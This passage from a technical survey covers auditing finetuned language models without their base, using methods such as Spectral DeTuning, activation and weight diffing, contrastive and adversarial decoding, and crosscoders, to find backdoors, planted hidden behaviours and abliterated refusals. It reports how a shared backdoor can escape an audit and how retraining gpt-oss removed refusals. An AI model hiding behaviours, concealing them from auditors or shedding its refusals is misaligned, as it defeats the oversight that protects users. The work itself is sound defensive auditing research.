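With only the first two finetunes, the base could be (7, 7, 7), but it could also be (8, 8, 7), with each finetune lowering one entry by 1. The third finetune rules out (8, 8, 7), because the change from (8, 8, 7) to (7, 7, 8) affects all three entries and so has rank 3. In general, three finetunes determine the base if their changes have low rank and point in unrelated directions.

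Horwitz and colleagues' method, Spectral DeTuning, does this for real models. For finetuned matrices W₁, …, W_n, it looks for a shared matrix W and separate corrections M₁, …, M_n that minimise

Σ ‖W_i − (W + M_i)‖², where each M_i has rank at most r.

It starts with the average of the finetuned matrices as its guess for W, then repeats two steps:

1. Subtract W from each finetuned matrix, and keep the r largest pieces of the singular value decomposition as M_i.
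2. Subtract each M_i from its finetuned matrix, and average the results to get a new W.

In the example, the first guess is about (7.33, 7.33, 7.33). The next two rounds give (7.11, 7.11, 7.11) and (7.04, 7.04, 7.04), and each round cuts the error to a third of its previous size. For real models, the method starts with a low rank and raises it gradually, which makes it faster and more accurate. It doesn't require training data or running the models.

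The auditor doesn't need to know r either. The difference between two finetunes has rank at most r₁ + r₂, and comparing all pairs gives enough constraints to estimate each rank. This estimate was right in all of the several hundred combinations Horwitz and colleagues tried.

They tested the method on models whose true base model they had. The errors below are the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared difference from the true weights, averaged over layers, so a drop of 1 means the squared error is ten times smaller.

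| Base model | Finetunes used | Error of a single finetune | Error of the rebuilt base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (ViT) | 5 | −4.6 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | −6.9 | −17.8 |
| Mistral 7B, supervised finetuning | 12 | −8.7 | −16.5 |
| Mistral 7B, preference training (DPO) | 8 | −9.9 | −22.1 |

The rebuilt Mistral models gave answers very similar to the original's. The Stable Diffusion finetunes came from an online marketplace, so the method doesn't depend on finetunes made for the experiment. Horwitz and colleagues made the Mistral finetunes themselves, training them on overlapping samples of the same data. The changes from finetuning probably overlapped too, which may be why rebuilding Mistral took more finetunes.

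The method has several limits:

- It recovers what all the finetunes have in common. If a vendor adds the same backdoor to the base and then makes ten LoRA finetunes from it, the rebuilt "base" contains the backdoor, and subtracting it hides the backdoor from the auditor.
- High ranks are harder. With only a few finetunes of the image classifier, accuracy dropped sharply at rank 32.
- Rounding may also get in the way. Developers often publish merged weights in 16-bit formats, and rounding every weight adds a small error of full rank to what should be a low-rank change.
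- It doesn't work for full finetuning, where the changes can have any rank. Horwitz and colleagues call this probably the hardest case and leave it open, and no published method seems to have solved it since.

Later work does not appear to have reduced the number of finetunes needed either. The closest work is modelDNA's analysis of merges, which solves the reverse problem of finding the merge proportions when the parent models are known.

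The method also doesn't help with gpt-oss. The Hugging Face model card for Jack Morris's finetune, *gpt-oss-20b-base*, lists 125 finetunes of gpt-oss-20b. These share gpt-oss-20b as their starting point, rather than the pretrained checkpoint, which OpenAI has not released. To recover that checkpoint, an auditor would need several LoRA finetunes made directly from it.

### Training gpt-oss back into a text-completion model

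According to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b* (2025), Morris first tried to get a base version of gpt-oss-20b by prompting it. When that didn't work, he trained it further. He reasoned that if most of what the model learned in pretraining is still in its weights, a small low-rank change might be enough to make it continue ordinary text again.

He trained the rank-16 correction on about 20,000 documents from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. It changed the feed-forward part of layers 7, 15 and 23. Training ran for 1,500 steps at a learning rate of 0.000002 and took four days on eight H200 GPUs. He kept the format of the documents close to that of the original pretraining data so that the model would return to its old behaviour without learning anything new.

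The resulting model continues text. Given "What is the capital of France?", it adds more quiz questions instead of answering. It also complies with requests that gpt-oss-20b would refuse, and it reproduced passages from three of the six books that Morris tried. It probably didn't learn those passages from the 20,000 web pages used in training, so reproducing them is fair evidence that the training made accessible text the model had memorized earlier.

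But much of the post-training remains. The model sometimes acts like an assistant when a prompt is formatted as a conversation, and with the original chat format it can still work through reasoning tasks, though somewhat less well.

People disagree about whether this counts as recovering the base model. After criticism online, Morris said that he had "recovered the base model's *distribution* with some error", meaning the probabilities it gives to text, not its weights. The other view is that he made a new model by finetuning gpt-oss-20b on web pages, which is literally what he did. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure the error without the real base model. A model that imitates FineWeb may also differ from the real base on code, mathematics or other languages.

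Someone could test the method on a chat model whose pretrained version is public, by checking whether retraining brings the model closer to that version on text unlike FineWeb. Morris told VentureBeat that he planned to try the method on chat models such as Qwen's.

For an audit, the more important question is whether subtracting Morris's model from gpt-oss-20b would reveal what OpenAI's post-training added. Nobody appears to have published a test of this. For the weights, the answer follows from how he built the model. If W is gpt-oss-20b and R is his correction, then

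W − (W + R) = −R.

The difference contains only his own correction, and most of the weights cancel exactly. It can be informative about OpenAI's post-training only to the extent that R happens to reverse that training.

Comparing the two models' activations and outputs might reveal more. Minder and colleagues found that a narrow finetune can leave a constant trace that makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Further training on web pages should reduce this trace, which would then show up in the difference between the two models. But the difference would also contain whatever else the FineWeb training changed, and it would be zero at every layer before the seventh.

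Comparing the model with a rebuilt base would probably not reveal a backdoor. Retraining on web pages that don't contain the trigger would do little to remove the backdoor, so both models would still have it and it wouldn't appear in the difference between them. The assistant behaviour left in Morris's model suggests that this happens, since habits that the web text didn't exercise seem to have survived. Researchers could check by retraining a backdoored model organism on web text in the same way, then testing whether its difference from the retrained version matches its difference from its real base.

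## Can another model or prompt replace the base model as a reference?

An auditor who can neither find nor rebuild the base model can still compare the finetuned model with something else. An ideal reference would lack whatever the finetuning added and match the base in every other way. Any other reference adds an error to the result:

h_finetuned(x) − h_reference(x) = d(x) + [h_base(x) − h_reference(x)],

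where d is the change from finetuning and the bracket is the mismatch between the base and the reference.

If the reference is a close relative of the base model, the mismatch between the two may be small. The auditor can also use the finetuned model under a different prompt, but that reference still contains the finetuning, so much of d, the change due to finetuning, cancels. An unrelated model doesn't contain the finetuning, but its mismatch with the base can be far larger than d.

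### An earlier version of the model

Suppose someone finetunes a chat model, and the auditor can get only the pretrained version. Subtracting the pretrained model's activations from the finetuned model's gives the combined effect of the chat training and the finetuning. In the earlier three-token example, the average activation of the base model (here, the chat model) for "the", "web" and "cake" was (100, 8, 0), and finetuning changed it to (100, 8, 5). If the pretrained model's average was (97, 9, 0), the auditor gets (3, −1, 5). "Cake" still ranks first, but if finetuning had added only 2 to it, "the" would have ranked first.

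Minder and colleagues tested pretrained models as substitute references in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They applied the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) to two chat models, Qwen3 1.7B and a Llama 3.2 model, each finetuned on five different sets of false facts, and compared them with the pretrained models instead of the original chat models. The traces were weaker than with the original chat models, but the investigator agent's grades did not drop significantly.

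The ADL paper concludes that the effect of the narrow finetuning on the activations dominates that of the chat training. This fits its finding that ADL could read almost nothing from chat training alone.

This is encouraging for an auditor who has only the pretrained version, although ten models are too few to show that it works as well as the true base. Each model was also finetuned on documents about a single subject, which leave unusually strong traces. Minder and colleagues didn't test what happens when the finetuner mixes in ordinary text, in which case a much weaker trace would have to stand out against the effects of chat training.

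With this reference, it is also harder to tell which stage of training caused a change. No chat developer would teach a model that cakes should bake at 450 degrees, so the auditor can safely attribute that belief to the later finetuning. But if the model has become more flattering, either the chat training or the later finetuning could be responsible.

### Detecting removed refusals

Hurtado tested the effect of a wrong reference in a different kind of audit, which combines two signals to look for "abliteration", an edit to the weights that stops a chat model from refusing harmful requests.

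The first uses the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in the reference model's activations. It measures how far apart the two kinds of prompt are along this direction in the audited model, then divides by the same distance in the reference. The ratio is near 1 if the refusals are intact and falls towards 0 as they disappear. The second signal uses the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of the difference between the two models' weights, in order of size:

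E₁ = average over weight matrices of σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

If someone has edited each matrix along a single direction, E₁ is 1.

Hurtado tried the audit on 57 public models whose refusals had been removed and 37 harmless finetunes, merges and chat versions. To see whether it works on new model families, he set the threshold for each family using only data from the other families. The table also includes AMS, an existing scanner that measures how well a model's activations separate harmful from harmless prompts.

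| Method | Needs a reference? | Removals detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMS, fixed threshold | No | 35% | 6% |
| AMS, compared with a reference | Yes | 42% | 20% |
| Activation ratio | Yes | 83% | 27% |
| E₁ | Yes | 72% | 11% |
| Activation ratio and E₁ combined | Yes | 90% | 11% |

The only method that used no reference found about a third of the removals. It also raised the fewest false alarms, so a looser threshold might have found more.

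Hurtado compared an abliterated Qwen3 chat model with the pretrained version instead of the original chat model. E₁ fell from 1.0 to 0.77 because the weight difference now included the chat training as well, but the audit still detected the abliteration. This is only one model, and abliteration is an unusually concentrated edit. A finetune that changes the weights in many directions would be harder to distinguish from chat training.

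So the audit can still work if someone mistakes a related model for the base, but not if they lie about which model is the base. Hurtado therefore wants the original publisher, rather than the uploader, to vouch for the reference, for example by signing the checkpoint.

### Amplifying the difference in outputs

An auditor can also use a reference while the model writes, to make it say more of what the finetuning taught. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, call their version contrastive decoding diffing. They give the finetuned model an almost empty start, such as "The", without chat formatting. They then score each possible next token v by

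score(v) = (1 + β) log p_finetuned(v) − β log p_base(v).

With β = 0, this is ordinary sampling from the finetuned model. With β = 1, each token's weight is p_finetuned² / p_base.

In an invented example, the finetuned model continues "Bake the cake at" with "350" 40% of the time and "450" 30% of the time, while the base model gives them 70% and 1%. The new weights are 0.4² / 0.7 ≈ 0.23 for "350" and 0.3² / 0.01 = 9 for "450", so the model now nearly always writes "450". To avoid nonsense, the method considers only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the finetuned model's most likely token.

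Brzozowski and colleagues tested this on 20 models from Minder and colleagues' study, all trained on false facts. An agent wrote a description of the finetuning from 50 samples, and a grader scored it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 required at least two specific facts. The method averaged 4 or more on 16 of the 20 models, while ADL averaged 2.4 across all 20.

Running the method with β = 0 shows how an auditor would do with the same prompts and no reference. The average grade fell from about 4.5 to 3.7 for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, and from 3.3 to 1.8 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The small model's ordinary samples reveal much of what it learned in finetuning, but the large model's samples reveal less because they also draw on far more earlier knowledge.

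If the auditor uses a relative instead of the base, the score changes by

β [log p_base(v) − log p_relative(v)].

Raising β therefore amplifies the mismatch as well as the finetuning. If a pretrained model is the reference for a chat model, the samples might be full of ordinary assistant phrases. No published test seems to have measured this.

Another finetune of the same base is also related to the model, but subtracting it removes whatever the two finetunes have in common. For example, a single language model wrote the training documents for all five subjects of the false-fact models, and it kept inventing the same expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez. In samples from the finetuned models, she appears as a cake researcher, the chair of a drug committee and a chief technology officer.

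Subtracting the cake model from the drug approval model would probably remove most mentions of her and leave the drug approval. The topic would be clearer, but the auditor would miss something that the finetuning added.

### Keeping only the largest change to the weights

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) tests two methods on the AuditBench models. One of them, SVD rank truncation, needs the base. As *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, a forum post, describes it, the auditor:

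1. subtracts the base model's weights from the finetuned model's;
2. uses the singular value decomposition to split each difference into pieces, and keeps only the largest;
3. adds these pieces to the base to make a new model;
4. asks the new model 15 general questions that invite it to confess to odd behaviour.

GPT-5 then reads the answers and makes ten guesses.

The post suggests that the largest piece holds the hidden behaviour and the smaller ones hold the training against confession, so dropping the smaller pieces should make the model more likely to admit to the behaviour. In one example, the hidden behaviour is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The full model admitted only to hedging too much, while the reduced model admitted that it might be too agreeable with users who claim certain professional affiliations.

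The method found the behaviour in 85% to 98% of runs on document-trained models, but in only 18% to 38% of runs on chat-trained models. This may be partly because the chat-trained models have little to uncover. Even before they were trained not to confess, they confessed only 10.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the document-trained models. The chat-trained models' weight changes are also less concentrated in a single piece.

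The post reports a higher average success rate for its method than for any of the original AuditBench tools, with the strong caveat that those tools don't need the base model. Its explanation of the pieces is unverified, and the post calls it speculative. In another model, which had learned 52 biases of the systems that scored its answers, the largest piece revealed none of these biases, and the largest three together revealed only three.

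A related model would be a poor substitute for the base model here. If the auditor subtracted the pretrained model from the finetuned one, the largest part of the difference might come from chat training. Adding only that part back to the pretrained model probably wouldn't produce a model that answers the questions sensibly.

### The same model under another prompt

Adversarial decoding, the second method in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, can work without the base model. It amplifies the difference between the finetuned model's logits and a reference's, which brings out tokens too unlikely to appear in normal samples. The reference can be the base model or a model prompted to behave safely, so an auditor with only the finetuned model can compare its logits with and without that prompt.

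According to the paper's abstract, adversarial decoding matches SVD rank truncation and "generalizes to settings without base model access" when it uses the safety-prompted reference. This is the most direct evidence so far that changing the prompt can replace the base model, but it doesn't establish that the two references work equally well. If the match with SVD rank truncation holds for both kinds of AuditBench model, adversarial decoding also adds little on the chat-trained models, which are more like ordinary finetunes.

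The safety prompt can expose a behaviour only if it changes that behaviour. Suppose a model trained to flatter its users starts its verdict on a bad poem with "Brilliant" 40% of the time, and the safety prompt lowers this to 5%. With the weighting from the cake example, "Brilliant" gets a weight of 0.4² / 0.05 = 3.2, eight times its original probability, which makes the flattery much easier to see.

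The result is different for the false claim about cake. A safety prompt is unrelated to oven temperature, so "450" keeps its probability of 30%. Its weight is 0.3² / 0.3 = 0.3, the same as before. The finetuning affected both sides of the comparison equally, so its effect cancels out.

By the same reasoning, a safety prompt should help reveal flattery, manipulation or bad medical advice, as long as the model still responds to the instruction. Most false facts, a preference for one brand of camera and a habit of mentioning whales should cancel out. A backdoor whose trigger is absent should also cancel out, because the model behaves normally with either prompt. The same would happen to a harmful behaviour that the safety prompt doesn't affect, which an auditor would particularly want to find.

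Different instructions would expose different behaviours. For example, an auditor could tell the model to treat all brands equally and see which tokens become less likely. But to choose an instruction, the auditor has to guess what the finetuning taught, which isn't necessary when comparing with the base model.

A prompted comparison also picks up normal reactions to the prompt. For example, any chat model may add warnings when told to be safe, and the auditor could mistake these for a sign of finetuning. Running the same pair of prompts on several other chat models would show which reactions are common. This seems worth testing because it would combine two imperfect references with different errors.

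An auditor who already suspects a particular behaviour can do the reverse and ask for it. Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, combine a model's normal predictions with its predictions under a prompt that calls for the behaviour:

score(v) = log p(v | x) + β log p(v | s, x),

where x is the conversation and s is the added prompt. They also supply the first words of the reply in the prompted version. Adding the terms favours tokens that the model might write anyway and that also fit the behaviour. The method excludes any token that falls below a minimum probability without the prompt.

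They tested this on Qwen3.5-4B with 100 conversations designed to bring out encouragement of self-harm. A judge rated how strongly each conversation showed the behaviour. The average rating was 51% for the best of several ordinary samples and 99.5% for replies produced with the combined predictions. These replies were no less probable under the unprompted model than the ordinary samples. A fuller version, which also improves the user's messages over several rounds, beat ordinary sampling in 30 of 32 combinations of four models and eight behaviours.

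All four were ordinary public chat models with no planted behaviour. A high score therefore shows that a model can plausibly behave badly, but it is almost no evidence about whether finetuning caused the behaviour. An auditor can use the method to support the claim that a model does X, preferably with an estimate of how often the model does X without the extra prompt.

### Comparing outputs with an unrelated model

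In a post on model diffing, Anthropic compares the method to reviewing a software update, where programmers read the 50 lines that changed instead of the whole million-line program. This advantage mostly disappears with an unrelated model, because the task is then like comparing two programs that different teams wrote from scratch, where nearly every line is different.

The auditor can't usefully subtract an unrelated model's weights or activations, because the same entry has no shared meaning in the two models. They can still compare what the models write. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, describe a way to do this:

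1. Send both models the same 1,000 prompts, taken from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Have a language model list the differences between each pair of answers.
3. Group similar differences, and summarise each group as a claim such as "model A uses more tables".
4. Have a language model judge check each claim on 500 new prompts.

The judge's verdicts give two scores. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the claimed behaviour appears more strongly in one model's answer than in the other's. Accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the claim names the right model.

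One test compared a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice with its base. The method found that the finetuned model gave unethical or dangerous advice, with 100% accuracy but a frequency of only 3.4%. It also found that the finetuned model's answers were shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

Kempf and colleagues didn't test unrelated models, but they did compare two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The share of answers with a table rose from 0.7% in one to 13.9% in the other. If two versions of one product differ this much in formatting, models from different companies probably differ in many such ways. In a list of differences ordered by frequency, the dangerous advice would come below all of these.

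A judge could still notice it, because ordinary chat models rarely give such advice. Almost any normal model can serve as the reference for behaviour that would be abnormal in any chat model. Differences in style, opinions or favourite subjects are much harder to interpret. For example, if an auditor compared a third party's Qwen finetune with a Llama model, Qwen's avoidance of politically sensitive subjects would stand out, and the auditor might wrongly attribute it to the finetuning.

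Comparing the finetuned model with several unrelated models would help show whether a behaviour is unusual, but it can't show that finetuning added the behaviour, since the model's whole family may share it.

Output comparisons can also fail when the true base model is used. Kempf and colleagues tested their comparison method on a Gemma model that secretly assumes its user is female. The method reported shorter, less detailed answers and more factual errors, but not the assumption about gender. They found that the model had never stated the assumption in its answers to those prompts. A second method, which used a sparse autoencoder to compare the same answers, also failed to detect it.

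*Building and Evaluating Model Diffing Agents* reports a similar failure. Its agents question two models to find differences between them, and they did better than agents with access to only one model when the change in behaviour was subtle. But on a model with a secret behaviour, they found real differences from the base without finding the secret. The post attributes this to the model organism. Whether or not that is the cause, an auditor can't assume that the first differences they find are the ones the finetuner intended.

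### Dictionaries shared by two models

A crosscoder compares the activations of two models without subtracting them. It is a kind of sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for both models, but gives each feature a separate direction in each model:

h_A(x) ≈ f₁(x)a₁ + f₂(x)a₂ + …,
h_B(x) ≈ f₁(x)b₁ + f₂(x)b₂ + ….

The strengths f are the same in both lines. If a feature has a large direction a in model A and a direction b close to zero in model B, it may represent something that only model A has learned. Because a and b can have different lengths, the two models don't need activations of the same size.

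*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses crosscoders to compare models with different architectures. It presents the method as a way to find unexpected behaviours in new models, but only as a first step that auditors must follow with other tests. That caution seems right, since even crosscoders trained on a model and its own chat version have made many shared features look exclusive to one of them.

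In an audit without the base model, the larger difficulty is again telling which features came from finetuning. A finetuned Qwen model may have thousands of features that a Llama model lacks, on subjects that Alibaba included in pretraining and Meta didn't. A few features from finetuning would be among them. The auditor could read the labels and test the suspicious features with prompts, but they could do much the same with an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the finetuned model alone.

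### Comparing how quickly models learn

Two models can also differ in how easily they learn a behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains 3% to 25% of a model's parameters on examples of a suspected behaviour and measures how much training the model needs to learn it. Models not known to show the behaviour need more steps, or more trainable parameters, than models that already have it. Training too many parameters removes the difference, presumably because any model can then learn the behaviour quickly.

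The method distinguished model organisms from controls that differed only in lacking the hidden behaviour. The tests included seven AuditBench models, and the paper also applies the method to naturally occurring behaviours in public models.

An auditor with only one model can run this training, but has to decide how many steps would be normal. A closely related model would be a better guide than an unrelated one, which may learn faster because it is larger or has seen more similar text. Without a closely related model, the auditor could train copies of the audited model on several behaviours of similar difficulty and see whether it learns the suspected one unusually fast. Judging which behaviours are equally difficult would be hard, though.
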